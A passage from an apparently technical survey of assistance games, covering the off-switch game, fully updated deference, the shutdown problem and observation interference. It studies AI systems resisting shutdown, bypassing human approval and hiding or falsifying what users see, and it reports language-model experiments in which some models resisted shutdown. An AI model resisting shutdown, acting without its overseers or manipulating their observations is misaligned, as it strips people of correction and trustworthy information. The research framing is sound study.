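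f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≤ f(S′ ∪ {x}) − f(S′)

whenever S contains everything in S′ and *x* is not yet in S. Adding up V_θ over many rounds preserves this property.

Submodular functions are useful because good approximation methods exist for them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use one that first lets each human action lead to a blend of responses, say 40% of crate A and 60% of crate B. This turns the search through separate menus into a continuous problem that standard methods can solve as the rounds go by. The algorithm then uses randomness to convert the blend back into a real menu.

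The factor 1 − 1/e comes from this last step. Suppose the human has *k* signals, only one crate holds the fruit she wants, and each signal calls up a share 1/k of that crate. The shares add up to a whole crate, so the continuous problem counts her as fully served. But if the algorithm draws one crate for each signal independently, all *k* draws miss with probability (1 − 1/k)^k. She gets her fruit with probability 0.75 if she has two signals and 0.67 if she has five, and the probability never falls below 1 − 1/e. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues draw the menu in a more elaborate way that has the same guarantee.

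### Why no fast algorithm can promise more

The best menu in the crate game is B and C, which serves all six fruits. Choosing the most useful crate first gives A and then either B or C, which serves only five. Three crates are easy to check by hand, but with many crates and signals this becomes the maximum coverage problem, which is to find the *k* sets that together cover the most elements. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some *k* sets cover everything from those in which no *k* sets cover much more than 63% of the elements.

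A fast learning algorithm that guaranteed a larger share could be used to tell these cases apart. One would turn each element into a preference and each set into a response, draw preferences at random and let the players learn. If some *k* sets cover everything, the players would probably find a menu that covers clearly more than 63%. If no such menu exists, they cannot find one, so the test gives no false positives. RP is the class of problems that have a fast randomised test of this kind. The existence of such an algorithm would therefore imply that RP = NP, which few complexity theorists expect.

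This limit applies to what an algorithm can guarantee for every game, and players may do much better in a particular one. The guarantee can also be weak. In the crate game, an assistant that ignores the cook's hands and always brings crate A meets it without any communication, serving four fruits out of six, or 67% of what the best pair achieves. In the pie game with two hands and two fillings, ignoring the cook earns only 50%, so the players have to learn at least part of a code to meet the guarantee.

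### Three sources of regret

So far, a single planner has chosen both policies. To let the players learn separately, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human run this planner herself. Before each round, it uses her past preferences to compute a policy for each player. She follows her half, and the assistant has to discover the other half from the rewards. The regret then has a bound with three parts:

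R_T(α) ≤ planner's regret + assistant's tracking regret + δT.

The planner's regret is what it would lose even if it controlled both players. Tracking regret is what the assistant loses while catching up with a target that occasionally changes. The last part allows for a probability δ that the planner changes its policies more often than expected, and it equals 1 when δ = 1/T.

Each change of plan can alter what the human's signals mean, so the planner should change rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly. The planner in the theorem changes its policies about √T times. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action, designed to recover when a previously good choice stops working. Its tracking regret grows roughly as the square root of the product of T and the number of changes, which gives √(T × √T) = T^(3/4).

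The players can speed this up by agreeing in advance on a codebook, made up of a random password and a way to spell out policies. The human can then announce each change, and regret grows only as √T, again up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on that rate. Halving the regret per round now takes about 4 times as many rounds, instead of 16. In the crate game with 1,000 rounds, the human would raise a hand 20 times to give the password and 4 more times to spell out the new menu. Those gestures would have nothing to do with the fruit she wanted.

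The assistant needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives. The human has to know the reward of every combination, solve a large optimisation problem again each round and follow the solution however badly the assistant responds. A program acting for her could do this more plausibly than a person in a kitchen. The results are proved mathematically but not tested in experiments. They also require that her preferences not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. If they can, then in a game with three preferences and two signals, any pair of learners can fall short of the best pair by at least a sixth of a point per round on average.

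### A code that the task suggests

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look for games in which the players can work out a code in one step of reasoning. Their pragmatic robot assumes that the human is teaching a literal robot and plays its best response to her, without reasoning any further.

In their block-building task, this reasoning depends on breaking a tie. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. If the prior probability of a square is below one third, a literal robot that always chooses its best response builds an L even for a human who wants a square. One of the last two blocks is then wrong, so she earns 0 wherever she places hers and has no reason to place it at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore let the imagined literal robot make occasional mistakes. A block at the side then has some chance of leading to a square, so it is the better choice for her. A human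 who wants an L does slightly better by placing the block on top. If both kinds of human always act on these preferences, a block at the side shows that the human wants a square.

They call a game action-separable if no two goals share a best teaching action and the team earns as much while taking these actions as it could if the robot already knew the goal. The robot then learns θ in one step, and the players earn as much as if it had known θ from the start. No pair of policies can earn more, so the one-step calculation solves the whole game exactly, however long it lasts.

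The cook's hand signals do not qualify. A cook who ignores the assistant has no reason to prefer one hand, so a literal robot learns nothing from the choice of hand, and a teacher has no reason to prefer one either. The algorithm detects the overlap and reports that it has no solution. In the block task, the reasoning can get started because an L allows two placements and a square only one. The paperclip game does not qualify either, because teaching slightly reduces the human's own output.

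Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use "corrigible" to mean that the human can convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed at first, as long as it had not ruled that goal out. This definition concerns steering the robot and does not settle whether the robot would let her switch it off.

They tested the method by computing the robot's beliefs in the block task, without human participants. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.01 in the square, a block at the side can raise a literal robot's belief to at most 0.02. A pragmatic robot's belief approaches 1 as β, the rationality it assumes in the human, increases. With the imagined literal robot's own rationality set to 1, as in their plots, their formulas imply that the belief passes 0.5 at a β of about 2.7 for a starting belief of 0.2, but only at about 270 for a starting belief of 0.01. If 99 people in 100 want an L, a block at the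 side makes a square more likely than an L only if fewer than about 1% of the people who want an L would put it there.

### An assistant that commits first

The coordination problem disappears if the assistant announces its policy. Once it has told the cook that left means apple and right means cherry, she doesn't have to guess the code. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a game in which the assistant commits to a policy at the start of each episode and the human then chooses hers. They prove that if she responds optimally, the best commitment does as well as the optimal pair of policies.

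The assistant still has to learn the reward function, which it never observes and which stays the same in every episode. In one test, the players move a cart through a grid of 49 squares with three hidden rewards. The assistant can unlock two doors at a time, so each policy it announces creates a different maze. The human's route through one maze fits many reward functions, but her route through a new maze can rule some of them out. After each episode, the assistant randomly picks a reward function that fits all her responses so far and commits to the best policy for it.

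Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the average regret of this method goes to zero if the human responds optimally and chooses at random between equally good policies, and the assistant sees her whole policy after each episode. They also assume that any reward function that would lead the assistant to a bad policy sometimes predicts her response wrongly, since otherwise the assistant would never discover the error. In simulations, the method had much lower regret after a few episodes than a learner that saw only her response to the first maze.

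If the human makes mistakes, the best policy to announce can depend on where the episode starts, so the usual step-by-step planning methods may fail to find it. Kleine Büning and colleagues offer approximations for this case. With simulated Boltzmann-rational humans, the assistant still learned more from changing the maze than from watching more routes through the same one.

This approach reverses the roles in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithm, where the human settles on a plan and the assistant learns to follow it. Here the human has to understand the assistant's entire policy before she acts. This is easy when the policy involves only two hand signals, but much harder when a neural network computes it.

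## A robot that can be switched off: the off-switch game

The human has a much simpler task in the off-switch game than in Kleine Büning and colleagues' game. A robot proposes one action, and she either allows it or switches the robot off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this model to work out when a robot has a reason not to disable its off switch.

A robot whose objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, a usage that dates from a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong. Soares and colleagues tried to add this property to a fixed objective. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of this work was a robot that was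 indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

### Act, switch off or ask

Let U be the value of the proposed action to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it, so U plays the part of θ. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a reward of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a reward of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. If she allows it, the reward is U, and if she switches the robot off, the reward is 0.

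A rational human allows the action whenever U is at least 0, so waiting earns max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as much as U and at least as much as 0. The same must then hold on average, which gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the most the robot can expect without consulting her, so deferring to a rational, informed human is never worse. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because she will sometimes stop a harmful action the robot would have taken, or allow a useful one it would have given up.

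For example, suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8, because the human switches the robot off if the action is harmful. The difference of 1.8 is the expected harm she prevents.

Even a confident robot gains something by asking first. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that is considering an expensive hotel for its user and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5.

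The human's policy is fixed here, so the robot faces an assistance POMDP. The result depends on her policy varying with U. If she allowed the action with the same probability *p* regardless of U, waiting would have expected value pE[U], which is never more than the robot could get without her. In the first example, deferring to a human who tosses a coin is worth only 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which can also switch a robot off but gives it no information about what she wants.

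### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε. She then blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and deferring is worth

2.8(1 − ε) − 1.8ε = 2.8 − 4.6ε.

This is more than 1.0 only while ε is below about 0.39. A robot that is certain the action is worth +4 gains nothing by deferring, and it expects to lose 4ε if she ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result that a robot that is certain about U has no reason to defer unless the human is perfectly rational. They don't think this is always bad, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

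Between these cases, the robot tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident. In the table, the values stay at +4 and −6 and only the robot's belief changes.

| Probability that the action is good | Gain from deferring to a human who never errs | Robot defers only if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

For a Boltzmann-rational human, who errs less when more is at stake, or any other whose probability π(U) of allowing the action varies smoothly with U, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from deferring. It assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

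Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because she is more likely to allow better actions, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if her overruling it had nothing to do with U, as with lightning.

Making a robot as uncertain as possible can make it less useful. Suppose the action is good 90% of the time and the human errs 20% of the time. Acting is then worth 3.0 on average and deferring 2.76. A robot whose designer has made it only 70% confident will defer anyway and lose 0.24 on average. Overconfidence is worse in this example. If the action is good 70% of the time but the robot is 90% confident, it acts and gets 1.0 on average, when deferring would have given it 1.88. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues'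 simulations, robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a narrow balance between too little uncertainty, which removes the incentive to defer, and too much, which makes the robot inefficient.

### Mishearing, and refusing to listen

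The robot may also misunderstand a human who makes no mistakes. Neth considers a noisy channel that sometimes turns her "yes" into "no" or her "no" into "yes". If this happens with probability ε in the hotel example, asking and then obeying is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than the 40 from booking without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. If the assistant mishears 2% of answers, it should expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 even after hearing "no", so it will book the hotel whatever it hears. It still has no reason to avoid hearing the answer. A robot can therefore have an incentive to learn from people without having an incentive to obey them.

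Neth also questions whether AI systems will always choose to learn. The argument for deferring resembles a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best action. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that do not assign precise probabilities, sometimes do better by their own standards if they refuse free information. The same is true of agents that are not sure they will update correctly, and exact Bayesian updating is so hard to compute that a real system could hardly be sure. Deferring is therefore not guaranteed, but these points don't show that refusals would be common. Deferring gains 1.8 in the first example, which leaves room for quite imperfect reasoning, but only 0.5 in the hotel example, which leaves less.

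Asking also has to take little of the user's time. If it takes 1 unit, the assistant in the hotel example should book without asking. Freedman and Gleave pointed out in 2022 that the original result requires human feedback to take no time or effort.

### When human and assistant know different things

The human in the original game knows everything that matters to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player some information that the other lacks. In the paper's example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has code that works on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the reward for running the code, and not running it earns 0.

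| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so she agrees. They earn an average of 1. In the optimal pair of policies, the assistant bypasses her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational. It runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0. She answers as before, and they earn an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

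The assistant does this because it cannot tell her what it knows. If it could say which code it had, it could always defer and they would earn 2.0. Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is optimal if the assistant can communicate everything it observes. It is also optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, even if she doesn't know the full state of the world. This is why deference worked in the original game. If her observations add nothing to the assistant's, it can do just as well by never asking.

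A second example shows that an assistant can defer less as the human learns more. This example has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the user can see only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2. The best plan is for the assistant always to ask and for her to agree only if she has version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. Once she can also tell version 1.0 from 1.1, the average would rise to 7/6 if the assistant still always asked. It rises to 4/3 if the assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. She can then infer from a request that the code is type B, so she can safely agree on version 1.1 and refuse on 1.0. To make the most of her new knowledge, the assistant therefore has to stop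 asking about code A.

Garber and colleagues found similar reversals when they gave the assistant less information or let it send more messages. In one construction, a single additional message turns an assistant that always defers into one that hardly ever does. More information or communication never lowers the reward an optimal pair gets, but informing the human better or letting the assistant send more messages can reduce her control. Garber and colleagues point out that the reward function may leave out some of what she cares about, in which case the loss of control could matter more than any gain in reward.

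In an optimal pair, she must also infer what she can from the fact that the assistant is asking. If she doesn't, giving her better information can lower the reward, so the assistant has a reason to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues built their examples by hand and leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

### Learning her utility from data

In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about U. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), it learns that belief from data. The human first sends a message listing her choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much she would like each option and how uncertain each estimate is. It can then replace her usual recipe with a new one, do nothing or leave the decision to her.

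| | Robot is certain of her utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human is rational | Deferring is never worse | Deferring is optimal |
| Human makes random errors | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the size of both |

These results match those of the original game. Benavoli and colleagues then simulated 1,000 humans who each sent 30 noisy preferences. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and how accurately they calculated that uncertainty made little difference. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, as the theorem implies. In practice, a system that learns what people want but discards its uncertainty will behave as if it were certain, however little data it has.

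Benavoli and colleagues also considered a human who cannot rank every pair of options. In one version, two recipes are too similar for her to tell apart. In another, she judges them by several standards, such as taste and health, and neither recipe is better on all of them. In this second version, if she is otherwise rational and the robot is uncertain, deferring is never dominated, meaning no other option is clearly better. This result is weaker than the one in the original game, because acting without her may also be undominated, and the theory does not determine which the robot will choose.

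People who train language models usually ask human raters to pick the better of two answers, without letting them say that the answers are incomparable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved that forcing a choice in this way makes a person look less rational than she is. Asked to choose between a tastier and a healthier risotto, she may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she has a single ranking will treat the reversal as a mistake, and the more mistakes it attributes to her, the less reason it has to defer to her.

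### An error that no order can correct

An off switch is most useful when something has gone wrong in the robot itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the robot's model of the reward is wrong. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the robot what to do. But in one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus in its reward formula, and the robot doesn't know it.

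Suppose θ is 1 and the human orders the safe action. A faulty robot can correctly infer from her order that θ is 1. It then calculates that the risky action is worth 2 + 52 = 54, and takes it. This happens in 5% of games, and the resulting loss averages 2.5 across all games. Even if the other 95% go perfectly, the expected reward is −1.05.

Giving her an off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. A faulty robot compares 0 for shutting down with 54 for continuing. Her order to shut down can change its belief about θ, but the risky action looks better than shutting down for either value of θ. Carey then tried several remedies:

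| Design | Best expected reward for the human |
|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey the switch | negative |
| Robot has to obey the switch | positive (0.9 if she always orders the safe action and switches off any robot that disobeys) |
| Robot has to obey, but can avoid situations where she could use the switch | negative |
| Same, with a large bonus for shutting down | 0 |
| Same, with a bonus equal to what it expects from continuing, if avoiding the switch costs a little | positive |
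| Same, if avoiding the switch brings a small benefit | negative |

With the large bonus, even the robots without an error shut down and do nothing useful. The smaller bonus is meant to make the robot indifferent to the switch, but an indifferent robot will act on any trivial advantage. For instance, it might dismantle the switch to use the parts elsewhere.

The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* is still correct, but it assumes that the robot's belief about U follows from a correct model. Carey notes that a wrong prior would do the same damage as the wrong sign. Designers who could rule out all such errors would have little need for a switch. Carey therefore argues for a switch that works as long as one small, carefully checked part of the system works, even if the prior or the reward function is wrong.

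In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt proved that a CIRL assistant shuts down when it should if four conditions hold: it has learned what the human values, it controls whether it shuts down, it knows what she has observed, and she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. The first condition fails in Carey's example, and the third fails in the file-deletion game.

An agent can still have a reason to avoid shutdown when its problem is modelled as a POMDP. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers any POMDP with a shutdown action that earns 0 forever and another action that permanently replaces the reward with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will prefer replacing the reward to shutting down, whatever it believes about the hidden state. An assistance game avoids this particular failure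 because the assistant tries to maximise the reward that θ defines, which it cannot rewrite.

### Fully updated deference

A robot that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns more. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects to the whole approach on these grounds. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection as a response from AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute to the Berkeley group around Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game.

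Arbital describes an AI that believes one of three utility functions is right and has begun to pursue the first. When it sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, it concludes that the first is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a compromise between those two would score 4 whichever is right, and that the humans, who know the answer, would score 6 on their own once the AI is off. The AI then prefers to shut down because that leads to the higher score.

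But it could also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one. If it is more capable than people are, it might score 10. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. The original game leaves this option out because the robot has only one action to propose. If that action is bad, the robot can do no better than switch off.

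The same problem appears in the earlier example with values of +4 and −6. Suppose the robot could disable the switch and investigate for itself whether the action is good, with a probability δ of getting it wrong. Doing so would be worth 2.8 − 4.6δ, compared with 2.8 − 4.6ε for asking the human, so the robot would bypass her whenever its own research was more reliable than her judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that the robot's deference depends on where else it can get the information it would learn from the human's decision.

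Arbital argues that making an AI believe it can never resolve its uncertainty would remove its reason to defer to people. The AI defers only because it thinks people act on the right utility function, and if they do, it can learn the function by watching them. If its uncertainty had nothing to do with human behaviour, it would instead maximise the average of the utility functions it considered possible, as it would a fixed objective.

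Shah does not think that the final refusal is a problem in itself. If a toddler in a rage wished that its parents were dead, parents who cared about the toddler would not oblige. An assistant that has really learned what people want may likewise be right to refuse an order that would harm them. It also would not stop learning early. If it had a billion years ahead of it, it would be worth using a thousand of them to learn a single fact about human preferences, as long as there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that this would double the value of everything afterwards.

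This reply assumes that the assistant's prior and human model are correct, and Shah says that nobody knows how to get them right. He also concedes that a slightly wrong human model could lead to a slightly wrong reward function, with disastrous results. But he doubts that a model would easily be so wrong as to treat murder as acceptable, because there is so much evidence that people object to it.

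Arbital in turn accepts that an AI that would reliably end up with the right values would not need to be corrigible, but worries that every prior anyone can currently write down would lead the AI to become confident in a wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten gives a comic example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is uncertain only about which colour humans would like. If people tried to switch it off, it could take this as evidence about the colour, but not as evidence against paperclips. The objection, like Carey's, is therefore strongest when the truth lies outside the possibilities the AI considers. Uncertainty among those possibilities can make the AI cautious for a time, but it cannot lead the AI to doubt that one of them is true.

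### How hard is the shutdown problem?

Philosophers have since studied the question more generally. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley defines the problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. An agent will try to keep the button unpressed if it expects to achieve more while running, and will try to get someone to press it if it expects to achieve more by being off.

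Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that Thornley's model leaves out the human's request. When people urgently ask an AI to stop, they give it evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an AI that cares about their preferences may then prefer to be off. Thorstad cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as the standard form of this solution. To show that shutdown is hard in the cases that matter most, someone would have to argue that AI systems will be badly confused about what people want, or largely indifferent to it, even when people state it emphatically.

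The reply holds only under the same conditions as the off-switch theorem. A request is useful evidence only to a system whose model allows that the request might be right. Carey's faulty robot is trying to serve the human and understands her order perfectly, but it ignores her because of a single sign error. Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show that such errors are likely in advanced AI, but the off-switch game does not show that they are unlikely either.

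Thorstad makes a similar criticism of a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar. They consider an AI in a situation it never met in training, and assume that it is equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that would have produced good behaviour in training. Many more of these functions reward staying on than shutting down. Thorstad objects that AI systems generalise from experience, so a system that has learned not to steal ordinary snakes will probably not steal an albino one.

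Experiments with language models give some support to both sides. Schlatter and colleagues told 13 models, partway through a set of maths problems, that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, resistance disappeared when they told the models exactly how to comply. However, these models all date from 2025, the task was harmless, and the experiment did not establish why they resisted.

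Other proposals try to protect the off switch without relying on uncertainty. Thornley suggests training agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths, so that they have no reason to extend their own. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. Suppose an agent in a simple game has two steps to collect coins, and can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects more coins. An agent trained to be neutral about length presses it only half the time, however many coins it gives up by not pressing.

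In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. If it became capable enough to overcome its safeguards, it would have a reason to shut itself down. The difficulty is that such an AI could also shut down when it is working properly, as Carey's robots with the large bonus did.

Benavoli and colleagues would instead give the human's instruction absolute priority. If she says "shut down", no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying, and if she says "stay on", the robot keeps working. The robot would still obey a shutdown instruction even if it were certain about everything else she wanted. But whether she prefers the robot on or off then depends on what she has just said, and they note that this dependence is hard to learn from data about her preferences.

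## When neither side sees everything: partially observable assistance games

In most of the models so far, the human and the assistant see the same world, and only θ is private. The file-deletion game was an exception, because the user knew her operating system and the assistant knew its code. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studies the general case, in which each player sees only part of the world. It identifies three reasons why an assistant that fully shares the human's goals might stop her from seeing something.

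### A game with two partial views

A partially observable assistance game, or POAG, adds observations to the tuple of an ordinary assistance game. After each step, the human receives an observation oᴴ and the assistant receives oᴿ, with probability

O(oᴴ, oᴿ | s′, aᴴ, aᴿ),

where s′ is the new state. The rest of the game is unchanged, except that each player's policy can use only what that player has observed and done, plus θ in the human's case.

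If the human's policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best response still means solving a POMDP. The hidden state must include everything the human has observed, since her choices depend on it. Finding an optimal pair of policies, however, is now as hard as solving a general Dec-POMDP, which makes it NEXP-hard.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the coordinator's problem stays small because θ is the only private information. In a POAG, the players' observations can be private too. Suppose each player receives one of two possible observations per step. After 10 steps, a player may have any of 1,024 histories, and the coordinator has to choose an action for each of them. With two actions available, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for that player, a number with 309 digits, compared with four for the cook with two fillings and two hands.

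The proof in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* shows where the difficulty comes from by turning a NEXP-complete puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle is to cover a huge grid with tiles when only certain tiles may lie next to each other. In the game, chance picks two squares and shows one to each agent. Each agent chooses a tile for its square without knowing the other's square, and they lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. To be sure of never losing a point, they must agree in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid, so finding a perfect pair of policies means solving the puzzle. The agents learn their squares one binary digit at a time, so a game of about 40 steps is enough for a grid of a million squares.

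### What counts as interference

Emmons and colleagues define interference using a method for comparing signals that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1951. A signal gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world. One signal is a garbling of another if someone who saw only the second could produce the first from it by adding noise or dropping details.

For example, suppose an oven has a light that shows whether the pie is done, and the light is right 90% of the time. If the assistant reverses the reading with probability 0.25, the light is right with probability

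0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

The 70% light is therefore a garbling of the 90% light. The converse is impossible, because it would require reversing the 70% light's signal with probability −0.5, so the 90% light is strictly more informative. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked, such as a light for the oven and a light for the fridge.

By Blackwell's theorem, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves, one signal is at least as informative in this sense as another exactly when it is at least as useful for every decision and every prior. One direction is easy to see. A cook with the 90% light could always add the noise herself and then act as she would have with the 70% light, so the better light cannot leave her worse off.

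But a more informative signal doesn't help with every decision. Two independent lights that are each right 75% of the time are more informative than one. Yet if the cook starts at even odds and only has to guess whether the pie is done, she will be right 75% of the time with either one light or two, because she is back at even odds when the two lights disagree.

An assistant's action is observation-interfering if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but would give the human a strictly more informative signal, whatever she does. An assistant that has to block her view to get the pie out of the oven is therefore not interfering. The definition doesn't depend on what she already knows, so hiding a fact she learned yesterday still counts as interference.

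### Hiding things to send a message

In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, the best assistant reveals its own errors. The assistant is installing CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The human can see whether it worked only if the assistant turns logging on first. She then either runs an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't, or does nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and the average reward rises from 0 to 0.5.

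This assistant has no private information, because the human's observations would reveal everything the assistant sees. Emmons and colleagues proved that every such game has an optimal pair of policies with no interfering actions.

Private information changes this. In the next example, there are 10 versions of CUDA. Some are available, and only some of those are compatible with the other software on the machine. The human sees a list of the available versions and picks one to install, receiving a reward of 1 if it is compatible. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible, and its only action is to remove versions from her list.

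If the assistant removes nothing, she has to guess. She picks a working version about 53% of the time if all combinations with at least one working version are equally likely, as Emmons and colleagues assume. If the assistant removes every incompatible version, she always succeeds. Removing a version only takes information away, so 1,023 of the assistant's 1,024 possible actions interfere, and every optimal pair of policies uses some of them.

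This example needs no agreed code, unlike the cook's hand signals. The human can take the list at face value and pick anything on it. The assistant hides versions only because it has no other way to tell her what it knows, much as Garber and colleagues' assistant bypassed its user. Emmons and colleagues proved that if the assistant can send her everything it observes, some optimal pair again has no interfering actions. But because real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, they expect that even assistants that can write to their users will still have some incentive to interfere.

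### Changing the choice to learn a preference

An assistant can also interfere to learn from the human. Suppose she is choosing one of two computers in a cluster for a job. A computer may be built around graphics chips (GPU) or ordinary processors (CPU), and the processors may be Intel or AMD. The assistant does not know whether she prefers GPU or CPU computers, but it will later have to choose between the two types for her. The right choice will be worth 10 and the wrong one 0.

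Sometimes both computers on offer today are CPU machines, one Intel and one AMD. The assistant can make one of them appear on her screen as a GPU machine. Her choice today is worth 1 if she gets the processor brand she prefers and 0 otherwise. The table assumes that her preferences are independent and each equally likely to go either way.

| What she sees and does | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
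| Sees the real choice, picks her favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Sees a false choice between GPU and CPU, picks her favourite type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Sees the real choice, picks the first computer to mean GPU and the second to mean CPU | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Sees the real choice, picks her favourite brand and tells the assistant which type she likes | 1 | 10 | 11 |

If she picks what is best for her now, the assistant's best response is to show her the false choice. An optimal human would make this unnecessary by using her choice as a code, as in the third row. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she would have to ignore which of the available computers she prefers and rely on the assistant to know the code.

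The last row shows a simpler remedy. Emmons and colleagues proved that if the human and the assistant can tell each other everything they know, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference, even though she chooses by immediate reward and takes what she sees at face value. Messages from the assistant alone would not be enough, since she has the missing information. Emmons and colleagues concede that the assistant could just ask if it had only one decision to make, but say that asking before every decision would be a burden. Their example leaves out that burden, so it does not show when misleading her would be better than asking.

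### Leaving out details for a human who makes mistakes

Sometimes an assistant has a reason to interfere even though neither player has private information. Suppose a human has to choose between two options for a terminal command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that tells her only which option is better. From the summary, she works out that the better option is worth 4 on average.

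A perfectly rational human would earn 4 with either page. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 earns

½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86

with the manual and

4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

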